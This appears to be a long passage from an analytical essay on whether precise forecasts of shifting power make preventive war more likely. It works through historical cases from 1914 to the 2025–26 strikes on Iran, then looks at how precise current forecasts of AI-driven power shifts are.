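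Copeland would reject the symmetry, since he argues in his reply to Trachtenberg that France and Russia would have preferred the existing peace or a negotiated settlement, and mobilised only because they rightly expected a German attack within days. Schuker adds that in France and Russia preventive thinking was largely confined to the military, which had little power there. If they are right, only Germany chose 1914 as the time for war, and the other powers were deciding how to meet an attack. Snyder's account of the alliance still helps explain why France and Russia did not give way earlier in the crisis.

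### Japan's fuel and the American fleet

Japan's deadline came from a shrinking stock of oil. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil Japan depended on. Japan's leaders then held a series of conferences between September and November to choose between a settlement with Washington and war.

Japanese planners in 1941 had two dated forecasts. One estimated how many months their remaining fuel would last, and the other projected the ratio of Japanese to American naval strength year by year. The ratio was going to worsen for Japan because the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme in 1940. Both forecasts were firm, since planners could measure the oil in their tanks and American warships would take years to build.

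In September Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. That date passed without an attack, and a new government under General Tojo Hideki reviewed the choice. In November the leaders set a new deadline of early December. Talks failed, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Japan's decision looks more like the known-date model than Germany's does, because Japan kept negotiating while it could still fight on tolerable terms. But the last moment to start a war comes well before the fuel runs out, because the war itself needs fuel. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 60 units of oil, uses 2 a month in peacetime and needs 40 to have any chance in a war. Its oil would run out after 30 months, but it must attack within 10. If peacetime use could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 units a month, the deadline falls between month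 8 and month 13. This is why an oil stock gives a narrower forecast than a guess about a rival's intentions.

The value of waiting those ten months depends on the chance of a diplomatic settlement. If that chance is 5 per cent each month, waiting until the deadline gives a 40 per cent chance of avoiding war. But each month brought American reinforcements closer, so Japan had some reason to attack before the deadline.

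Washington could also have moved the date by resuming sales. Snyder describes how states such as Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan between the wars tried to reduce their economic dependence by seeking influence over foreign markets and raw materials. Established trading states responded with measures including arms racing and embargoes, which made the dependence more dangerous. In 1941, American pressure that might have restrained Japan also gave the advocates of war a deadline.

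### Why the weaker side attacked

Japan was already weaker than the United States. Levy observes that weaker states rarely adopt a preventive strategy against a stronger rival whose lead is growing, and he calls Japan an important exception.

The decision looks odd in the two-period model. If the declining state has a 0.3 chance of winning today and 0.2 tomorrow, and war costs each side 0.1, then war today is worth 0.5 to the declining state over both periods. Peace tomorrow will be worth 0.1 to it, so it needs a share of at least 0.4 today to keep the peace. The rising state would gain from offering that share, since it would get 0.6 today and 0.9 tomorrow, a total of 1.5, compared with 1.3 from war. Something must therefore have kept the stronger side from making the offer.

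In 1941 the terms were part of the obstacle to an agreement. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and Japanese leaders were unwilling to abandon what they had fought for there. American leaders may also have doubted that Japan would attack a much stronger country, and so seen little need for concessions. The forecast of naval strength could have encouraged both governments to stand firm, because American leaders could expect time to favour them and Japanese leaders could expect a later agreement to be worse.

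In a commentary published alongside Levy's, Copeland traces Japan's decision for war back to the Depression, when new trade restrictions threatened to cut the country off from badly needed resources. He argues that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline and chose a desperate war as the lesser of two evils. Levy likewise says that Japan worried most about its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with American economic power, whereas Germany in 1914 worried most about how large Russia's forces would be by 1917.

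Levy also cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to accept more risk when they expect a loss. This gives precision an effect that the earlier models left out. Suppose a leader feels a loss as the square root of its size, so that a loss of 100 feels only twice as bad as a loss of 25.

| Choice | Average loss | How bad it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, with a certain loss of 49 | 49 | 7.0 |
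| Peace, with an equal chance of losing 0 or 98 | 49 | 4.9 |
| War, with a 36% chance of losing nothing and a 64% chance of losing 81 | 52 | 5.8 |

The leader goes to war if the forecast decline is certain and keeps the peace if the forecast is vague, even though the average decline is the same. War is the worse choice on average in both cases, and Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. A precise forecast makes war attractive because it leaves fighting as the only chance of avoiding a loss.

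This mechanism fits Japan's decision well, since Japan was choosing between a certain fuel shortage and a war with a very uncertain outcome. But it would be hard to confirm. Levy warns that leaders' attitudes to risk are difficult to measure even in a single case, and a leader who thought the American terms ruinous might have chosen war without being unusually willing to take risks.

Japan's forecast was both precise and pessimistic, and the two effects are difficult to separate. If the planners had been unsure whether the fuel would last one year or three, they would still have expected Japan to be at America's mercy before long. In the unknown-date model, a window that is likely to close soon favours an even earlier attack. The forecast's precision may therefore have allowed a few more months of diplomacy, while its pessimistic average explains why the leaders thought they had to choose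 at all.

### What two wars can and cannot show

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are included here because they ended in war, which limits what they can prove about dated forecasts. Suppose the declining state has a dated forecast in 20 of 100 power shifts, and two of those 20 lead to war. Whether dated forecasts make war more likely depends on how many of the other 80 also lead to war.

| Wars among the 20 with a dated forecast | Wars among the 80 without one | What a dated forecast does to the risk |
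|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 2 (2.5%) | Raises it |
| 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) | Makes no difference |
| 2 (10%) | 20 (25%) | Lowers it |

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both had dated forecasts and both went to war, so these two cases alone cannot show whether dated forecasts make preventive war more likely. A proper comparison would also need cases in which leaders considered preventive war but did not start one, and these are not rare. *Restraints on preventive war before 1914* (2014) notes that the great powers considered starting a preventive war at various times between 1871 and 1913, and the debates of 1875 and 1887 in Berlin ended without one.

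Historians also argue about some wars more than others. Jervis remarks that the debate about 1914 would look very different if the war had ended quickly, and that scholars do not agonise over responsibility for the Franco-Prussian War partly because Prussia won it quickly. Disastrous wars leave behind inquiries and published documents, so researchers know much more about the forecasts that preceded them. Those records can mislead, since leaders who want a war have a reason to exaggerate how little time remains. Case studies also tend to focus on the attacker and, Levy complains, neglect the rising state, so it is often unclear whether that state feared an attack or was trying to buy time.

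Two cases can disprove a general rule. All the great powers could see Russia's military programme, yet they went to war, so a foreseen shift in power does not always lead to negotiation. Moltke expected a catastrophe and Japan attacked a much stronger country, so the prospect of a terrible war does not always prevent one. Germany went to war three years before the date its generals feared, so a state with a deadline may not wait for it.

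Comparing decisions within each country gives better evidence than comparing the two wars. In December 1912 Moltke asked for war and the emperor postponed it, but in 1914 Germany fought. By then the forecast had a date, but Germany also faced a crisis in which its ally wanted to act, and France and Russia had become more willing to fight together. Any of these changes could explain the different outcome. Japan let its October deadline pass without attacking but attacked after the December one, although its estimates of fuel and naval strength had barely changed. The new government was willing to give diplomacy a few more weeks, but not to let a second deadline pass.

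## Declining states that held back or postponed a strike

Governments have often believed that their last good chance to stop a rival was slipping away, yet held back or attacked only many years later. These cases can be compared with Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 by asking when leaders expected to lose that chance, how that estimate changed and what they did while they waited.

### Britain and France in 1936

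On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the treaties of Versailles and Locarno had closed to German forces. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, wanted to drive them out, but France would act only with British support. *British-French appeasement* reprints a memorandum of 8 March in which the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, advised his colleagues to discourage any French attack. Britain withheld its support, and France did not attack.

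Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that Britain made concessions to Nazi Germany to buy time. British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. They thought the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour, but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. They had a reason to wait because they expected Britain to be stronger by a roughly known date.

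In New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016), Scott Silverstone argues that the future was too obscure in 1936 to justify starting another great war. Nobody of stature in Britain wanted to back France, including Winston Churchill, who later claimed to have foreseen what was coming. In a 2019 Carnegie Council interview, *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, he adds that British leaders did not know what Hitler would do and feared that a strike would guarantee a second great war.

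The two accounts disagree about whether British leaders expected a war anyway. A small model with illustrative numbers shows what follows from each belief. As in the model of Moltke's choice, victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and war damage subtracts 0.2. A lasting peace is worth 0.7.

| British leaders' belief about a later war | Chance of winning rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | Chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.45 |
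|---|---|---|
| Certain | Wait (0.35 against 0.25) | Fight now (0.35 against 0.25) |
| An even chance | Wait (0.53 against 0.25) | Wait (0.48 against 0.35) |

If British leaders expected their position to improve, as Ripsman and Levy argue, they had reason to wait even if war was certain. Doubt that war would come, which Silverstone emphasizes, would also have been reason enough to wait, even if Britain's position was getting worse. Since either belief alone explains the decision, it can't show which one leaders held. Rearmament doesn't settle the question either, because a government that merely feared war would also have rearmed. Britain stopped making concessions in March 1939, close to the date by which it had hoped to recover, but Hitler occupied Prague that month, which would have hardened British policy whatever the state of its forces.

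Britain's forecast that its position would improve was partly right. By 1940 it had the radar stations and modern fighters it had lacked four years earlier, but the German army had grown enormously and France fell in six weeks. Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France most feared the German army, while Britain worried mainly about German air power. France's opportunity to strike was therefore shrinking while Britain expected to gain by waiting, and France would not act alone.

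Silverstone describes the French as ready to fight if Britain agreed. Levy, summarizing Silverstone's research, says French leaders were reluctant too, because both governments feared that even a successful war would lack public support and leave an unstable peace. Flandin may not have spoken for many of his colleagues.

### The American monopoly and the year 1954

The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945, and its intelligence agencies regularly estimated how long its monopoly would last. In 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. They repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. The test came ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most likely one, so a government that had planned to attack just before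 either date would have acted too late.

The United States had no plan for a preventive strike while it alone had atomic weapons, and such a strike was less promising than that monopoly suggests. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union.

The 1949 Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly but not the American advantage. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) traces officials' views of the shifting nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, and finds that the idea of using the advantage before it disappeared had much wider support than historians had recognised. The important date was now when Soviet bombers would be able to devastate the United States.

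In January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the work from February to April, as his biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. The resulting report, NSC-68, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, when Moscow might be tempted to launch a surprise attack.

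For the years in between, the upper estimate was often nearly twice the lower one. Because the projected stockpile doubled roughly every year, a twofold error in the number of bombs would shift the date when the stockpile would reach a given size by only about a year.

Some officers did not want to wait. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), American airpower theorists thought that strategic bombing worked best for the side that attacked first. No defence could stop every bomber, so the logical course was to destroy them on the ground. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, warned a crowd in Boston that the country would suffer if it sat idly by. Soon afterwards the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

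NSC-68 rejected preventive war and recommended a large military build-up instead. American defence spending more than tripled over the next few years, although it took the Korean War, which began in June 1950, to persuade Truman and Congress to pay for the build-up. The 1954 date thus led the United States to hedge by rearming. Trachtenberg finds that in the winter of 1950–51 American officials thought they were too weak to risk a confrontation with Moscow. By 1953 new bombs and bases had made them much more willing to threaten escalation in Korea. The build-up had strengthened the American position, contrary to the trend that NSC-68 had projected.

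The window then began to close again because the Soviet Union was working on thermonuclear weapons. In May 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union could threaten the American mainland with them. President Eisenhower rejected this, and a statement of national policy later that year ruled out preventive war. He had asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. Like Bismarck, he objected to the consequences of a successful war, so a better estimate of Soviet bomb production would not have met his objection.

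Levy suggests that leaders may also delay because they would suffer any political damage from a war they started, while the harm from waiting often falls on a successor. Truman left office in January 1953, more than a year before the date in NSC-68. But Eisenhower was president when that date arrived in 1954, and he did not attack either.

The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War is hard to reconcile with the view that dated forecasts lead to strikes at the last moment, since American leaders had a date, an advantage and several advocates of war. It also fits poorly with Copeland's argument that a power shift is more likely to lead to preventive war in a world dominated by two great powers. The sceptical view fits best, although NSC-68's date did affect policy by giving officials a reason to rearm quickly.

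### China's first bomb

American estimates of when China would first test a nuclear bomb moved later in the early 1960s. In December 1960 intelligence agencies thought the test would probably come in 1963, and no earlier than 1962 or later than 1964. By July 1963 they had moved the likely date to late 1964 or 1965, so the expected wait had fallen by only about a year in two and a half years. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed American planning over these years from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

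Leaders can easily put off a decision when the forecast date keeps moving back. President Kennedy was more alarmed by China's nuclear programme than many of his advisers were, and he looked for help instead of acting alone. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

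At the State Department, Robert Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb would change much less than Kennedy feared. China would have few weapons, and using them would invite destruction by a far larger American arsenal. An attack might delay the programme by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had found every site.

The forecast became much more precise in August 1964, when satellite photographs convinced analysts that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, would be ready for a test within about two months. They still thought that China lacked the nuclear material and would probably not test before the end of the year. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation, though they would reconsider if fighting with China broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

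By September 1964 the window for a preventive strike was only months from closing, and American leaders knew it would close soon. The advisers held back because they thought the coming shift in power was small and the risks of a strike were large. This fits the sceptical position, because the United States would probably have attacked if a sharp forecast led governments to strike at the last moment whatever the other circumstances.

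The test also showed that an attack might well have failed. American analysts had expected China to make its first bomb from plutonium and had concentrated on a suspected plutonium plant, but China used enriched uranium. A strike on the plutonium plant would have started a conflict without stopping the test.

In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, urged President Clinton to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. New America quotes his warning that the dangers would be far greater in two or three years, when North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year. Clinton chose an agreement that froze the reactor, and North Korea did not test a weapon until 2006. Perry's forecast was based on an uninterrupted programme. It was useful for judging how long Clinton had to negotiate, but of little use for judging when North Korea would get a bomb if the talks succeeded.

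### Israel, Iran and the zone of immunity

In 2011 and 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, argued that Iran's nuclear programme was approaching a "zone of immunity". He meant that so much of the programme would be underground that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it, whether or not Iran had decided to build a bomb. The crucial site was Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. In November 2011 Barak told CNN that Iran was probably about nine months from reaching the zone of immunity.

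As in the known-date model with a rival that hardens its targets, Israel's window to strike would close when Iran finished digging. The United States had heavier bombs and could strike later than Israel could, so the Obama administration asked Israel to wait. But if Israel waited, it would depend on an American promise to act later. Israel could not enforce that promise, so relying on an ally raised the same commitment problem as relying on a rival.

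Barak's nine months passed without an attack. He later said that he and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had wanted to strike in these years but that the military and other ministers had opposed it. In September 2012 Netanyahu gave the United Nations a new deadline based on Iran's uranium enrichment rather than the fortification of its nuclear sites. He drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb and said that by the following spring or summer Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to begin the final stage of enrichment. Iran turned part of its stock into material for reactor fuel and stayed below the line. It signed an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers in November 2013 and a fuller one in 2015.

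Sabotage had also delayed Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet, a computer virus used by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. In the interview with the Carnegie Council, Silverstone said that it set Iran back by several years, though others estimate a shorter delay. He distinguishes such covert measures from open attacks because they are less likely to provoke revenge.

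American officials said that the 2015 agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the time at one or two weeks. Turning that uranium into a usable weapon would take much longer. Still, the estimate for producing the uranium had been short and fairly precise for some time, and Israel had not attacked.

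Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps towards making a nuclear weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within a few months. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Both governments could see Iran's uranium stock growing, but they disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb.

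Netanyahu also said that he ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned the attack for the end of April. By November, Israel had killed much of the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group Iran had counted on to retaliate, and had destroyed important Iranian air defences. The Syrian government, another Iranian ally, fell in December. An attack therefore looked much less dangerous than it had a year earlier. The timing suggests that the lower risk mattered at least as much as the new intelligence, although Israel could have acted on both.

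A closed window can also reopen, as it did for Israel in the thirteen years between Barak's warning and the attack. Israel's own bombs could not destroy Fordow in 2012 or in 2025, but on 22 June 2025 the United States bombed it. A government that attacked in 2012 because it thought its chance would disappear for good would have been wrong. If closed windows reopened half the time in the unknown-date model, the expected loss would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and the yearly hazard that triggers a strike would double to about 13 per cent.

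Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, warns that people who ask for more time for diplomacy are often trying to stall military action indefinitely. Whatever the motives for asking in 2012, the delay produced an agreement and thirteen years without an Israeli–Iranian war. It also left Iran with more highly enriched uranium than it had in 2012.

The attack made the forecast less precise. Fighting stopped on 24 June, and the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by one or two years, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency had initially estimated a delay of months. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a stock they had been able to measure before the attack. Levy points out that if the target can rebuild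 within a few years, the benefits of a strike may be too brief to justify the risk. A state that strikes may also lose much of the information it needs to judge when its rival has rebuilt.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. The second attack came about eight months after the first, sooner than the Pentagon's estimate would have required. The expected date of an Iranian bomb cannot fully explain it, because the two governments now also spoke of destroying Iran's missiles and bringing down its leadership. The second attack fits Silverstone's warning that a preventive attack deepens a rivalry, but it could also mean that the first attack did too little.

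### What the statistical studies measured

Statistical studies can cover far more cases than these histories. Douglas Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) examined many pairs of states and found little evidence that those in decline are more likely to go to war.

The result depends on how one measures decline. Levy objects that studies of this kind use a single index of national power, combining military, economic and demographic indicators, which captures gradual growth but can miss sudden jumps. If a state with 15 per cent of the world total on each of six indicators increases its share of the two military ones to 21 per cent, the index rises only to 17. If the state builds its first nuclear weapon, the index may not move at all. Russia's railways, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme all gave rivals a preventive motive, and Levy thinks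 the standard indicators capture none of them adequately.

Lemke's approach also uses recorded changes in power instead of the changes leaders expected. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson identified this problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a measure of the shift a state could have expected and found that larger expected shifts made preventive war more likely. This supports the commitment problem explanation and suggests that earlier tests found little partly because they measured recorded shifts instead of expected ones.

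Bell and Johnson measured the expected size of the shift in power, which is the same for a precise forecast and a vague one with the same average. A researcher could add each statistical forecast's margin of error, but this would measure the precision of the researcher's own method. A government with good spies might be much more certain than that margin implies, and one with no spies might be less certain.

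Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, as well as cases in which governments only considered an attack, such as the American debates about China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. These conditions indicate how hostile a future nuclear power might be, but they don't measure when its weapon would be ready or how sure anyone was of the date.

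None of the three studies measures forecast precision. Bas and Coe's test of intelligence estimates comes closest, but it too measures only how near the danger seemed.

The American estimate of July 1948 placed the most likely date of the first Soviet nuclear test three years after the earliest possible date, while the December 1960 estimate for China had a gap of only one year. A researcher could run a better test by recording this gap for every surviving estimate and checking whether narrower ranges led to more attacks when the expected date was the same.

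Attacks are so rare that any effect of forecast precision would be hard to detect. Bas and Coe had 219 cases. If half had sharp forecasts and half had vague ones, and these led to attacks in 6 per cent and 2 per cent of cases respectively, a standard test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 750 independent cases, and repeated estimates of the same programme are not independent.

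Governments also choose how precise their forecasts are. They spend more on watching a rival they are considering attacking, so precise forecasts could be more common before attacks even if precision had no effect on the decision. A researcher would do better to study changes in precision that the government did not choose, such as those caused by a defector's unexpected report or the expulsion of inspectors, and compare the government's plans before and after.

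## How precise forecasts of AI-driven power shifts are now

In late 2026, forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive were spread over decades, whereas American estimates of the date of the first Soviet nuclear test had been spread over a few years. Forecasts for AGI included 2027, the 2030s, and about 2050.

### Dates from 2027 to 2116

Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly *State of AI Report*, ended his October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean essay on how to score such a prediction, contrasts Benaich's with LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

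The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new dates for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The most distant forecast dates come from a survey of AI researchers discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field.

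| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | An AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
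| LEAP panel | AGI, as defined above | 2050 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

The two survey dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Differences in definitions and question wording each explain part of the spread in the table. Sarma and colleagues say that wording can move an answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. But they also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

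Sarma and colleagues found that forecast dates had moved earlier under every major forecasting method. Earlier dates are more alarming but not necessarily more precise. Between two surveys held a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. A 48-year change in one year shows that the automation estimate was imprecise.

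A government could give more weight to the forecasters with the better record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

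If the same ratio held over longer periods, OpenAI's target of March 2028, which was 16 months away in November 2026, would mean any time up to late 2030. There is little reason to expect it to hold, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look more accurate than they are over 18 months of fast progress.

### A forecast that moved twice in a year

The AI Futures forecasts show how quickly a fairly confident estimate can change. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (Observer, 2026) reports that the group moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By August its dates were slightly earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that better evidence had made the group somewhat more confident. Less than three months later,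 the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. It also estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason for the November change was a study by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. At Anthropic's invitation, a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less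 than 4 per cent.

A forecaster who is surprised by a 4 per cent event should doubt either the model or the new measurement, and the measurement is vague. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, compounded so that a doubling becomes a speed-up of about 1.7, AI's own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure would not have surprised many people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

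Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from the new evidence, and their results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, a much narrower range than the one in the table. But most of these methods assume that a recent trend at Anthropic will continue, and several rely on METR's figure or on the staff's own reports, so if those inputs are misleading, many of the estimates will be wrong at once.

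A government also has to decide how far to believe a group like this when the LEAP panel says 2050. The unknown-date model, with the same payoffs as before, shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast forecast implies a 60 per cent chance each year that the window closes and the slow forecast implies 2 per cent. A state that gives the two forecasts equal weight should never strike, for a payoff of 0.22. It strikes at once if it gives the fast forecast more than about 72 per cent of the weight. In this example, disagreement among experts helps prevent a strike, but a single persuasive study could remove that protection within weeks.

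The example assumes that the window closes when the AI arrives. None of the forecasts above is about power, so they don't support that assumption.

### From a new capability to a power shift

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the demonstration of a capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society. Almost all the forecasts concern demonstration. RAND's review also excludes the relative capabilities of different countries, which is the comparison that matters most to a declining state.

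An analyst would need at least four more estimates to turn a date for AGI into a forecast of how a war would end.

The first is how quickly firms and governments would adopt the technology. The surveyed researchers expect full automation of labour to come long after machines can do every task, which suggests that they expect adoption to be slow. The Observer article argues that even if AI progress stopped today, institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb what already exists.

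Armed forces would then have to use AI to improve their chances of winning. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He says there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, nobody can say with much confidence whether faster decisions would help the side that made them.

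How long a lead would last is just as uncertain. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

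The rival can respond, for example by copying the technology, negotiating or strengthening its defences. The leading state can also slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow development together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Every forecast date for an AI-driven power shift therefore depends partly on a political decision that nobody has yet made.

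A more precise forecast of when AGI will arrive removes only some of this uncertainty. Suppose forecasts of AGI are typically off by about five years, and estimates of the time from AGI to a real shift in military power are also off by about five years. If the two errors are independent, the error in the date of the power shift, which is the date that matters for war, is about seven years. If researchers cut the first error to one year, the combined error falls only to about five years, a reduction of less than a third.

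The power shift may also never happen. Suppose the leader's lead will last between 6 and 24 months, and its armed forces would take between 6 and 36 months to make use of it, with every length in each range equally likely. The lead then outlasts the delay only 30 per cent of the time. If the delay were between 6 and 18 months, the figure would be 67 per cent, and knowing the exact date of AGI would change neither figure.

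The strongest reply is that these steps may not be independent. AI that could automate research might also speed up its own adoption by factories and armies, so an early date for AGI would also imply a short delay before adoption. Supporters of the fast forecasts tend to believe this. If they are right, the date is more informative about power than the figures above suggest. But a government would also have to believe this, and METR's evidence about Anthropic does not test it.

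### Signals that could sharpen the forecast

Computing capacity is the easiest signal for an outsider to observe, because AI developers need very large data centres and many chips. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the few inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a foreign government that tracked only chips and data centres would have missed it.

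Task-length measurements estimate the longest task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete half the time. The lengths in METR's series grew steadily for years, which made the series a popular basis for predictions. But according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, 12 hours was already close to the longest task length that METR's set of tasks could measure, because longer tasks are expensive to build and check. In August, Lifland and colleagues also argued for relying on the series less, because it is unclear what task length, if any, would show that AI could replace human programmers, and because people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards.

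Other tests have a similar problem, since leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. This evidence is useful, but it does not show when a power shift would occur.

The share of AI research done by AI comes closest to what a worried government would want to know. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's published graph of automation levels and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

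This signal is also the hardest to check, because the companies collect the data and have their own reasons to publish or withhold it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

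METR's own estimate does not rely on those polls, but it depends on choices of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the speed-up at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times if models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to check. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It also thought the estimate could be too low if AI automates more of the research.

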